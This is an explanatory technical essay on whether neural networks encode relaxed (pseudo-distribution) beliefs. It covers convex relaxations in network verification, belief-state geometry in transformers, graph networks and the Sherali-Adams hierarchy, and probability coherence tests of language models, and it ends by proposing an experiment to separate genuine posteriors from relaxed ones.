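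The most developed case is a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work there, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. It instead describes the network by the coefficients of a polynomial, which it supplies as advice. ARC reported in 2025 that the advice would fit within the allowed length and could probably be learned during training. It still had to sum an infinite series built from the coefficients, which it could do by brute force only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

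Progress since then has mostly been on problems without learned parameters. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) covers random logical formulas, random permanents and the overlap of random half-spaces. The center does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem" that involves turning learned structure into advice, according to its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026).

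Very small trained networks have also proved difficult. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and a model with 432 is still not fully understood despite substantial effort. By comparison, the random networks on which cumulant propagation beat sampling have four hidden layers of width 256 and more than 300,000 parameters.

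## The case for relaxations as safety bounds, not beliefs

Engineers already apply convex relaxations to the activations of trained networks in neural network verification. They aim to prove that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in some region, such as every image that differs from a given photo by at most 1% in each pixel. Exact verification is coNP-hard in general, so most verifiers look for the worst output over all activation values that pass a list of checks. If even that output is within the limits, the network is safe for every input in the region. If not, the result may be a false alarm, because those activations may not come from any input. The verifier then tries to rule out that worst case, and the method never requires anyone to believe that it can occur.

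### A network that always outputs zero

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and three rectified linear units (ReLUs):

h₁ = relu(x)
h₂ = relu(−x)
g = relu(h₁ − h₂)
output = h₁ − g

Since h₁ − h₂ always equals x, g always equals h₁ and the output is always 0. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 0.1.

The standard linear relaxation replaces each equation y = relu(z) with three inequalities. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, they are

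y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The three inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains this part of the ReLU's graph, so researchers call this the triangle relaxation. Here every unit's input lies between −1 and 1, so the third inequality becomes y ≤ (z + 1)/2.

The values x = 0, h₁ = h₂ = 1/2 and g = 0 satisfy all of these inequalities and give an output of 1/2. This is the highest output the relaxation allows, because g ≥ 0 and g ≥ h₁ − h₂ together limit the output to the smaller of h₁ and h₂, and the relaxation also requires h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.

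Each unit's values make sense as averages over several inputs:

| Unit | Average input | Average output | Values of x that produce these averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 1/2 | −1 half the time, +1 half the time |
| h₂ | 0 | 1/2 | −1 half the time, +1 half the time |
| g | 0 | 0 | 0 every time |

Each row is possible on its own, and its last column shows the only way to get those averages. But x can't be 0 every time and also be −1 or +1 every time. The triangle relaxation doesn't rule this out because it only requires neighboring units to agree on averages, whereas Sherali-Adams would require them to agree on whole distributions.

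A verifier can remove this false alarm by splitting the problem at x = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, then h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and g = x. If x is between −1 and 0, then h₁ and g are both 0. No unit switches on or off within either half, so the relaxation is exact and gives an output of 0. Repeated splitting, called branch and bound, always reaches an exact answer eventually, but the number of cases can double with every unit that might switch.

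### The semidefinite version

In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) built essentially a degree-2 SoS relaxation of all the inputs and activations together. They wrote each ReLU in its polynomial form and used each variable's known range to limit its average square.

For a single unit, the semidefinite relaxation can be looser than the triangle. If z lies between −1 and 2 and averages 0, the triangle limits the average of y to 0.667, while the semidefinite relaxation allows 0.707. Its advantage is that it considers units together. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and we want the maximum of relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂). The true maximum is 2. The triangle relaxation gives 3, because it lets both units be as large as possible at once. The semidefinite relaxation gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

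The difference between the linear and semidefinite bounds grows with the size of the network. For one hidden layer of m units with d inputs and random weights of ±1, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the linear bound on the sum of the activations is at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m.

However, their relaxation also allows 1/2 for the network that always outputs 0. Let x be −1 or +1 with equal probability, give h₁ and h₂ their correct values, and always set g to 0. When x = 1, g should be 1, so setting it to 0 breaks the rule that g ≥ h₁ − h₂. The relaxation still allows this because it enforces the rule only on average, and h₁ − h₂ averages 0.

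Multiplying pairs of inequalities together catches the error. Both h₁ and g − h₁ + h₂ should be non-negative, so their product should be too, but in the false solution it averages −1/2. The three ReLU equations also imply

(g − h₁)² + (h₁ − h₂ − x)² + g·h₂ + h₁(g − h₁ + h₂) + (h₁ − x)(h₂ + x) = 0

The first two terms are squares and the other three are products of non-negative quantities. With the product checks included, every term must average 0, including (g − h₁)², so the relaxation gives the correct output.

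*(DNN)^2* (2026) develops this approach for real verification problems. It builds on an earlier result that verifying a feed-forward ReLU network is exactly equivalent to a completely positive program, a type of convex problem. Such programs are intractable, but the SoS hierarchy provides a series of tractable approximations. According to the paper, existing semidefinite verifiers omit constraints needed to describe the network fully, which can create gaps like the one above.

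### Certified images in 2018 and 2019

The early experiments mostly concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Raghunathan and colleagues tested three networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, where an attacker could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the networks had a single hidden layer of 500 units. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units, and its training included adversarial examples.

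| How the network was trained | Attack succeeded | Semidefinite relaxation couldn't certify | Linear relaxation couldn't certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| To have a small semidefinite bound on its gradient | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| To have a small linear-relaxation bound | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| On adversarial examples | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The true share of vulnerable images lies between the attack column and either of the columns to its right. For the third network, the semidefinite relaxation narrows this to between 9% and 18%, while the linear relaxation gives no useful upper bound. The semidefinite calculation took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 for the linear one.

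The linear relaxation worked well only on the network trained to suit it. About 20% of that network's hidden units could switch on or off within the allowed changes to a typical image, compared with 75% for the first network. A unit that can't switch doesn't need the triangle relaxation, so the linear method is exact for it.

The linear results may have been weak because fast verifiers solved the relaxation only approximately. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested this by solving it exactly, which took more than 22 CPU-years. They showed that the triangle relaxation sets a limit, which they called the convex relaxation barrier, for a large family of verifiers that relax each unit separately, including those that work on the dual problem.

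These are some of their MNIST results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units:

| Training | Allowed change per pixel | Vulnerable, according to an exact solver | Not certified by the best linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% to 48.7% | 65.7% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% |
| To have a small linear-relaxation bound | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% |

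For the adversarially trained network, solving the relaxation exactly reduced the uncertified share from 71.3% to 61.6%, but at least 27 percentage points of the 61.6% were still false alarms. For the network trained with the relaxation in mind, fewer than 3 percentage points were false alarms. These figures are bounds because the exact solver had an hour for each problem and didn't finish some of them.

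Salman and colleagues also measured how large a change to an image each network could be guaranteed to withstand, using ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photos. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest change an attack needed was 1.5 to 5 times the largest change the relaxation could certify. Untrained networks with random weights gave similar results. So cumulant propagation predicts the average behavior of wide random networks well, but their worst case isn't easy to bound.

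### Limits on what relaxations can express

Even if training can shrink the gap, it cannot always close it. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) showed that the triangle relaxation cannot exactly analyze any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers, even though the function is so simple.

The obvious network for max(x, y) computes y + relu(x − y). When x and y lie between 0 and 1, its largest true output is 1, but the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to output 1/2 at x = y = 1, which gives 3/2. Adding units or layers doesn't make the relaxation exact. Any finite network that computes the maximum has a small patch around some point on the line x = y where each unit either never switches or switches exactly along that line. On that patch, the relaxation is at least as tight for a single-layer network of the form above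 as for the original network. Since it isn't exact for the single-layer network, it isn't exact for the original either.

The results are more encouraging for functions of one variable. With the right network, a looser method that tracks only an upper and a lower limit for each activation can analyze any increasing or decreasing piecewise linear function exactly. The triangle relaxation can also do this for convex functions, which curve only upward. A relaxation that treats all the units in a layer jointly can do it for every continuous piecewise linear function of one variable.

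The method in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also gets around the barrier for two variables, by considering all of a unit's inputs together instead of only their weighted sum. In the maximum network, this can add the true inequality relu(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which limits the output to 1.

But treating a layer's neurons jointly also has a limit, according to *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024), which considers the tightest possible convex relaxation of each whole layer. In the network that always outputs 0, the possible pairs (h₁, h₂) form two line segments, because one of the two values is always 0. Any convex set that contains both segments also contains (1/2, 1/2), the midpoint between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The rest of the network computes the smaller of h₁ and h₂, so even this relaxation allows an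 output of 1/2. Multiplying the output by 1,000 leaves the true output at 0 but raises the error to 500.

Relaxing several layers at once doesn't remove the problem in general. If the relaxation covers any fixed fraction of the layers at a time, short of all of them, Mao and colleagues can bring the error back by separating the two halves of such a network with enough layers that only copy their inputs. They call this the universal convex barrier.

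This result concerns relaxations that describe a fixed block of layers with linear inequalities, so it doesn't cover the product checks above, which link all the layers. Mao and colleagues also prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version that their layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction needs the exact answer in advance, so it isn't practical. Splitting the input into pieces is more practical, and the tighter relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-unit one in the worst case and sometimes needs exponentially fewer.

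### Verification in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition compares verifiers on standard problems and hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part that year. Eleven took part in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, or about 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108 solved.

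The best tools combine cheap linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple shows how much the splitting contributes. It looks for an attack and then tries linear bounds, with no splitting, and it proved only 544 properties. (It also ran without a graphics processor.)

None of the tool descriptions mentions semidefinite programming, and higher levels of SoS appear only in research on smaller problems. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020) used the hierarchy to bound how fast a network's output can change. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) studies degree 4 and gives an exactness result for a restricted class of networks with one hidden layer.

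Enforcing only part of the semidefinite condition takes less computation. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) checks selected pairs of rows in the moment matrix instead of the whole matrix. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this was competitive with α,β-CROWN and orders of magnitude faster than semidefinite methods. But pairwise checks alone can miss a lot. For example, three ±1 variables that all disagree with one another would pass every check, even though this is impossible.

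The competition's largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but many others were tiny. The networks verified in its language benchmark were classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. They took a language model's numerical summaries of sentences as input, and the language model itself was not verified.

Networks trained for verification can still be hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six such image classifiers, on which α,β-CROWN attempted 60,000 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It ran out of time on 2,994. Two of the classifiers allowed changes of up to 2 on a 255-point scale to each color value in CIFAR-10 photos:

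| Network | Correct on unchanged photos | Correct and certified | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network was slightly more accurate, but the verifier could certify less of its behavior.

### From bounds to beliefs

Verification gives an analyst a reason to be careful with relaxed descriptions of a network. Their quality depends on the network as well as the relaxation, and can differ between two networks that compute the same function. For example, a network that outputs the constant 0 directly has no gap, while the three-unit version has a gap of 1/2. Another benchmark in the 2026 competition, Relusplitter, rewrites networks so that they behave identically but have more units that can switch, which makes them harder to verify.

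A degree-2 pseudo-distribution could therefore be nearly realizable for one network and far from realizable for another, so an analyst would have to check each case. Developers could train networks to keep the gap small, but an analyst who receives a finished network can't control how it was trained. Baader and colleagues note that training for certification severely reduces ordinary accuracy, and that the loosest common relaxation, which tracks only upper and lower limits, has worked better in training than tighter ones, apparently because its bounds are easier to optimize.

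Even a perfect bound doesn't give a best guess, because verification starts from a region of possible inputs, with no information about how often each occurs. In the three-unit network, h₁ can be anything from 0 to 1. Its average is 0.25 if x is uniform between −1 and 1, and close to 1 if x is usually close to 1, but the bounds are the same in both cases.

Adding the uniform input's mean and variance to the plain semidefinite relaxation only narrows the range for the average of h₁ to between 0 and 0.289. That range could reveal a bad estimate from another method, but it gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 0.25 to one of 0.1.

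The relaxed solutions behind different bounds also don't combine into a single belief. In the triangle relaxation, the highest output comes from h₁ = 1/2 and g = 0, while the lowest, −1/2, comes from h₁ = 0 and g = 1/2. The verifier optimizes each solution for one worst case, not for plausibility.

Someone who treats pseudo-distributions as beliefs could reply that branching is just further reasoning, and that a bounded reasoner may keep a relaxed belief until it has the compute to reason further. This reply is more persuasive for the 2,994 problems that timed out than for a three-unit network that takes two cases to solve. But a problem that the verifier can't settle still has no probability.

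A failed certificate can still be evidence that an image is vulnerable. Raghunathan and colleagues attacked their images and measured how far the correct label's score stayed above the highest score of any other label. The lead averaged 4.5 for images that the semidefinite relaxation had certified and 1.2 for those it hadn't, so a stronger attack might succeed on some of the uncertified images. An analyst could estimate how likely an uncertified image is to be vulnerable by comparing certificates with attack results on many images, without treating any relaxed solution as a description of the network's activations.

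## Whether trained networks encode true posteriors or relaxed ones

Researchers can look for a network's beliefs by training it on data from a source they control. They calculate the posterior, which is the distribution an ideal reasoner would hold after seeing the same data, and search for it in the activations. Ordinary distributions have matched the activations very well in these experiments. But almost all the experiments use problems whose exact posterior is easy to compute, and the case for pseudo-distributions rests on problems where the posterior is hard to compute.

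### Belief states in transformers

A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state and update these probabilities with Bayes' rule. The current probabilities form the observer's belief state.

The Mess3 process has three hidden states, each with its own token (A, B or C). In one version, at each step the process stays in its current state with probability 70% or moves to each of the others with probability 15%. It then emits the resulting state's own token with probability 60% and each other token with probability 20%. Before any tokens arrive, each state has probability 1/3. After one A, state A has probability 60% and the other two have 20% each. When a second A arrives, the observer first accounts for a possible move, which changes the probabilities to 48%, 26%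 and 26%. The observer then multiplies each by that state's chance of emitting A and rescales, which gives about 73.5%, 13.3% and 13.3%.

Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible token sequences form a fractal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict Mess3's next token. They then fitted a linear probe, a formula that estimates the belief state as a weighted sum of the network's 64 activations just before its output. The probe recovered the fractal in detail, including on the 80% of the data held out in cross-validation. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the same procedure mapped every input to the center of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone doesn't produce the fractal.

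In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so the network might have represented only those probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore also tested a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. The representations contained information that would help only with later tokens, although recovering it required activations from every layer.

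### Updating by addition

Bayes' rule works through tokens in order, but a transformer's attention layer handles all the earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what belief updating looks like under this restriction. If S is the current hidden state, the formula is

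P(S) + Σₜ [ P(S | token t) − P(S) ]

It starts from the prior and adds a separate correction for each token, as if that token were the only one. In the example above, the latest A adds 26.7 percentage points to its state's probability. The earlier A adds 55% as much, or 14.7 points, because the process may have changed state since. Together with the prior, these corrections give 74.7%, close to the exact 73.5%.

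In small transformers trained on Mess3, the attention weights shrank with distance at the predicted rate. The activations after the attention layer formed a fractal that matched the formula but differed from the fractal of exact belief states. The multilayer perceptron that follows mapped these activations to nearly the exact belief states.

The sum need not be a distribution. Suppose each state emits its own token 80% of the time instead of 60%. After three As, the formula gives one state a probability of 120% and the other two −10% each, while the exact values are about 94%, 3% and 3%. The formula's values aren't a degree-2 SoS pseudo-distribution either, because a state's indicator equals its own square and so can't have a negative pseudo-expectation. But Piotrowski and colleagues found a close match to the formula only when states emit their own token between 20% and 60% of the time,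 so the activations may never go this far outside the triangle.

The architecture can also prevent an accurate update. If Mess3 moves to each of the other two states more than a third of the time, an A is evidence for the state associated with it now but against that state one step later, so the sign of its influence alternates with each step. Attention weights can't be negative, and transformers with one attention head learned an incomplete version of the belief states and predicted worse. Adding a second head fixed this by supplying the negative terms.

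### Several hidden variables at once

The number of dimensions needed to represent a joint belief grows quickly with the number of hidden variables. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a single stream of tokens that combined five independent processes. A joint belief over all five varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10, and the network used about 10. When the researchers made the processes slightly dependent, so that separate beliefs lost some accuracy, the network still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions only later in training.

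Early in training, then, the network's belief is wrong in a different way from a relaxation. The product of the five separate beliefs is always a genuine distribution, but it omits the correlations, so the error resembles the presumption of independence more than a pseudo-distribution.

Separate beliefs about the parts of a process can be exact even when the parts interact. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint behavior of two simulated agents that react to each other. Linear probes recovered the belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. The network also used these beliefs to make its predictions. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, the network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to the one that Bayes' rule gives for the new combination.

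Some processes need infinitely many hidden states, yet a short vector with a simple update rule can predict them perfectly. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) found that networks learn these vectors. For one such process, similarities between the network's representations matched those between the ideal vectors with an R² of at least 0.99, compared with 0.36 for an approximation that uses ordinary hidden states.

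Riechers and colleagues point out that these vectors always give a genuine distribution over future tokens. Every prediction about something observable is therefore possible, unlike with an unrealizable pseudo-distribution. The vectors may still look like relaxed beliefs, because they don't always correspond to a probability distribution over hidden states.

Large language models also form belief states, even for processes that first appear in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Inserting a different belief state shifted the models' predictions toward those implied by that state.

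That range probably overstates how much the models know about each process. Probes did surprisingly well even on sequences in which each token depended on at most the one before it. The researchers had also selected processes with low randomness. The models' predictions were also worse than their activations would suggest. Qwen3.5-9B was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used more realistic text, written by a teacher model while a hidden process steered the teacher among eight states. A student model trained on this text encoded a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs.

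These experiments show that networks can learn accurate Bayesian inference when it requires little computation, but the experiments can't distinguish a posterior from a pseudo-distribution. In Mess3, degree-2 SoS gives each of the three states a non-negative value, and these values sum to 1. Every pseudo-distribution over the hidden state is therefore a genuine distribution, so the two hypotheses predict the same activations. To tell them apart, researchers need problems with many interacting variables, where exact inference requires too much computation.

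### Graph networks and Sherali-Adams

Graph networks are a natural case to study because they process hard combinatorial problems directly. A message-passing graph network gives each vertex a vector and updates it in each round using the vectors of its neighbors. A chain of theorems connects these networks to the Sherali-Adams hierarchy.

The chain starts with color refinement, also known as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test. It compares two graphs, starting with every vertex the same color. In each round, two vertices of the same color get different colors if they have different numbers of neighbors of some color. If the two graphs ever have different numbers of vertices of some color, they are not the same graph with the vertices relabeled. Christopher Morris and colleagues proved in 2019 that a message-passing network whose vertices all start with the same features can distinguish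 two graphs only if color refinement can.

Color refinement corresponds to a linear program. Let X_uv be the "probability" that a relabeling sends vertex u of one graph to vertex v of the other. The program requires every row and column of X to sum to 1, and AX = XB, where A and B are the graphs' adjacency matrices. It has a solution exactly when color refinement fails to distinguish the graphs.

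For example, every vertex has two neighbors in both a ring of six vertices and a pair of separate triangles. Color refinement therefore never introduces a second color, and a message-passing network gives both graphs the same output. Setting X_uv = 1/6 for every u and v satisfies the linear program, although no relabeling turns one graph into the other.

Requiring genuine distributions on pairs of vertices isn't enough to distinguish the two graphs. Each vertex has two neighbors and three non-neighbors in both graphs, so the program can send joined pairs to joined pairs and unjoined pairs to unjoined pairs, all with equal weight. Requiring genuine distributions on three vertices is enough, because a vertex's two neighbors are never joined to each other in the ring but always are in a triangle. Three consecutive ring vertices therefore can't be matched to any three vertices in the other graph.

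Albert Atserias and Elitza Maneva extended the correspondence to higher levels. The k-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test colors groups of k vertices. They proved that its levels interleave with the Sherali-Adams levels for this problem. Martin Grohe and Martin Otto showed that the two sets of levels don't coincide, and gave a modified linear program that matches the test exactly. Morris and colleagues designed networks that pass messages between groups of k vertices. These networks can't distinguish graphs that a version of the k-dimensional test fails to distinguish.

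These theorems limit what such networks can distinguish, but they don't show what the networks encode. A network that gives the ring and the triangles the same output need not contain the table of 1/6s, and most tasks don't involve relabelings. The limit also disappears if each vertex starts with a different random vector, because these vectors act as labels. The networks in the next two experiments can start this way.

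### Embeddings as semidefinite solutions

*Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?* (Yau, Karalias and colleagues, 2023) presents OptGNN, a graph network built around a semidefinite relaxation. For maximum cut, each vertex i has a unit vector vᵢ, and the dot product vᵢ·vⱼ serves as Ẽ[xᵢxⱼ]. Gradient descent on the relaxation is a form of message passing, because each step subtracts a multiple of the neighbors' vectors from each vertex's vector and then rescales the result to length 1.

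On the triangle, this can leave the set of true distributions after one round. Suppose the three vectors start in a plane at angles of 0, 90 and 180 degrees. Their dot products sum to −1, the lowest value that any true distribution allows. After one round in which each vertex subtracts half of each neighbor's vector, the angles between the vectors are about 108, 108 and 143 degrees. The sum is then −1.43, so no distribution over ±1 values has these dot products as its pairwise averages. Further rounds bring the sum toward −3/2, the degree-2 SoS limit.

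OptGNN replaces the fixed update with matrices that it learns in training. For a broad class of problems in which the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible, Yau and colleagues proved that some choice of weights, with a polynomial number of layers, gets arbitrarily close to the optimum of a suitable semidefinite relaxation. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee. (The conjecture is a widely used but unproved assumption about which problems are hard to approximate.)

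The theorem only shows that suitable weights exist, and it needs vectors with at least as many dimensions as the problem has variables. In practice the researchers used far fewer dimensions, where the relaxed problem is itself NP-hard, and the weights adapted to typical examples. These are the results for random formulas with 100 variables and 400 clauses of three literals each (a literal is a variable or its negation):

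| Method | Average number of unsatisfied clauses |
|---|---|
| Low-rank semidefinite solver | 12.38 |
| Gradient descent on the relaxation | 6.85 |
| OptGNN | 4.46 |
| WalkSAT, a classic local search, one run | 0.94 |

OptGNN did better than both methods that work on the relaxation directly, so it had evidently learned something about typical formulas that the relaxation doesn't contain. On the maximum cut problem, it cut an average of 16,387 edges in random graphs with 400 to 500 vertices, within 1% of what the commercial optimizer Gurobi found in one second.

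The researchers also used OptGNN's final embeddings to prove upper bounds on the maximum cut of graphs with 100 vertices and 1,000 edges. These bounds were within about 20 of the semidefinite solver's and took 0.02 seconds to compute, compared with 0.5 for the solver. But OptGNN's designers put the relaxation into its loss function, so its success doesn't show that networks with ordinary training tend to discover relaxations.

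### Networks trained for satisfiability

A better test is NeuroSAT, a graph network that learns only from yes-or-no answers about whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment. Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024), in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, trained a simplified version with a vector of 16 numbers for each literal. It classified 85% of formulas correctly. When it correctly classified a formula as satisfiable, the vectors gradually separated into two clusters, one for true literals and one for false.

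The clusters often give a satisfying assignment, although the training never included one. On 5,000 satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, the network solved 80% from one random start and 89% from 32. Hůla and colleagues reached 94% with 16 starts by fixing the variables whose vectors were closest to a typical "true" or "false" vector, simplifying the formula and running the network again. On Sudoku puzzles, the same method raised the success rate from 17.5% to 51.5%.

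Researchers tested the connection with semidefinite programming on several hundred formulas with two literals per clause. After each round of message passing, they treated the dot products between the network's vectors as a solution to the relaxation and calculated its objective value. The value rose over the rounds but stayed below the solver's optimum. A solver that started from the network's final vectors closed most of the gap. In one example, the largest changes involved the vector for "true", which the network doesn't represent explicitly and which the researchers had to estimate.

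This is weaker evidence for relaxed beliefs than it may seem. Hůla and colleagues center the vectors and rescale them to length 1 before taking dot products. A table of dot products between unit vectors never has a negative eigenvalue and always has 1s on its diagonal, so any set of vectors, even random ones, would pass the degree-2 SoS checks. The objective should also rise for any method that is getting closer to a good assignment. Hůla and colleagues point to similarities with belief propagation, which passes estimated probabilities between variables and clauses. When belief propagation converges, its estimates agree on the variables they share, as in Sherali-Adams, but need not pass the SoS checks.

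### When no solution exists

Barak's bounded observer assigns probabilities to a formula's solution even if the formula has none. The satisfiability network may instead just be searching for a satisfying assignment. When Hůla and colleagues removed its final layer and classified formulas by how clearly the vectors formed two clusters, the accuracy was again 85%. So the network seems to answer "unsatisfiable" when no clear clusters appear, but it can't prove that no solution exists.

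Without clear clusters, the vectors could represent a relaxed solution. They could also represent a genuine distribution over assignments that break only a few clauses, or just an unfinished search. For example, the triangle's coloring puzzle becomes a formula with six clauses, two for each pair:

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂), and likewise for the other pairs

If the two variables in a pair have different values, both of the pair's clauses hold, and if they have the same value, one clause fails. At least one pair must agree, so no assignment satisfies more than five clauses, and no distribution over assignments averages more than five. Degree-2 SoS lets each pair agree with probability 1/4, so it allows an average of 5.25.

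An average between 5 and 5.25 would therefore show that the dot products fit no distribution over assignments. Hůla and colleagues compared their network's objective with the relaxation's optimum. Comparing it with the true maximum number of satisfiable clauses would be more informative, because the objective can exceed that number only if the dot products fit no distribution over assignments.

### Incoherent answers from language models

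Language models state probabilities directly, which makes their consistency easier to test. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold weather on the same day. They combined the answers into identities that should equal 0, such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

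The answers systematically violated these identities. Errors were larger when an identity had more plus signs than minus signs, as they are for people.

Zhu and Griffiths favor the explanation that the underlying beliefs are coherent, and that a model in effect draws a few samples from a genuine distribution and pulls the result toward 50%. Suppose the true values are 30%, 20% and 50%, in the order of the identity above, and the model combines eight samples with a prior equivalent to two more. The average answers are then 34%, 26% and 50%, so the left side is 10% instead of 0. Incoherent answers therefore don't show that the underlying belief is incoherent.

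Newer models are more consistent, but not perfectly so. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven of them on the law of total probability, P(X) = Σ P(z)·P(X | z). For example, a model might estimate the probability that a report is true, then estimate it again assuming a careful source and assuming a careless one. The first estimate should equal the average of the other two, weighted by the probability of each source. The mean gap between the direct estimate and the weighted average was less than two percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it was 0.37 in log-odds, or about nine points when probabilities are near 50%.

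Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from lasting disagreement. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26. GLM's came mostly from changes in wording, which averaging would reduce, while much of Gemini's persisted across wordings. Four of the seven models showed clear signs of lasting incoherence. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

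Neither set of failures supports pseudo-distributions, because a degree-2 pseudo-expectation would satisfy both identities. If a and b are 1 when events A and B happen and 0 otherwise, then "A or B" is a + b − ab and "B and not A" is b − ab. Zhu and Griffiths's identity follows from linearity. So does the law of total probability, since P(z)·P(X | z) is the value assigned to X and z together, and these values sum to P(X) over all z. Answers that come from a pseudo-distribution must pass every low-degree check and can fail only higher-degree ones.

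Work on contextuality, an idea from quantum physics, comes closer to the kind of failure that would suggest a relaxed posterior. A set of local distributions is contextual if no single distribution over all the variables could produce them. *A Model of Anaphoric Ambiguities using Sheaf Theoretic Quantum-like Contextuality and BERT* (2022) illustrates this with four variables, a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂, and a distribution for each pair of an a with a b. *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models* (2024) looks for the same pattern in language on a large scale. But each context is a separate experiment, and statistics from different contexts can disagree for that reason alone. A test of a network's beliefs would need the distributions for all the pairs to come from a single run.

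### A test that could separate the hypotheses

The same four variables could provide such a test. Let each be +1 or −1, and consider a puzzle that requires a₁ = b₁, a₁ = b₂, a₂ = b₁ and a₂ ≠ b₂. The first three requirements force a₂ = b₂, so at most three of the four can hold. The hypotheses set different limits on the average probability that a requirement holds:

| Source of the network's estimates | Highest possible average | Passes degree-2 SoS checks? |
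|---|---|---|
| Genuine distribution | 75% | Always |
| Degree-2 SoS pseudo-distribution | 85.4% | Always |
| Degree-2 Sherali-Adams | 100% | Not always |
| Separate estimates with no shared constraints | 100% | Not always |

A network could easily learn all 16 outcomes of a puzzle this small, so the conflict would have to be part of a larger problem, such as a formula with hundreds of clauses. Researchers would calculate the true and relaxed limits for that problem separately. They could train a probe on smaller, solvable problems to estimate the probability that two variables agree, with exact posteriors as the correct answers, and then apply it without further training to problems with hidden conflicts. The probe should estimate each pair separately, because one that takes dot products between unit vectors would pass the SoS checks automatically.

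An average above 75% wouldn't be enough to show that a network encodes a pseudo-distribution, because if the true average is exactly 75%, random errors will push the estimate above it about half the time. The researchers would therefore need to test many problems and repeat the runs from different starting points. They would also need to check the full table of pair estimates for negative eigenvalues. A pseudo-distribution would repeatedly exceed the 75% limit without producing any, whereas random errors would often produce them when the true table is close to the limit.

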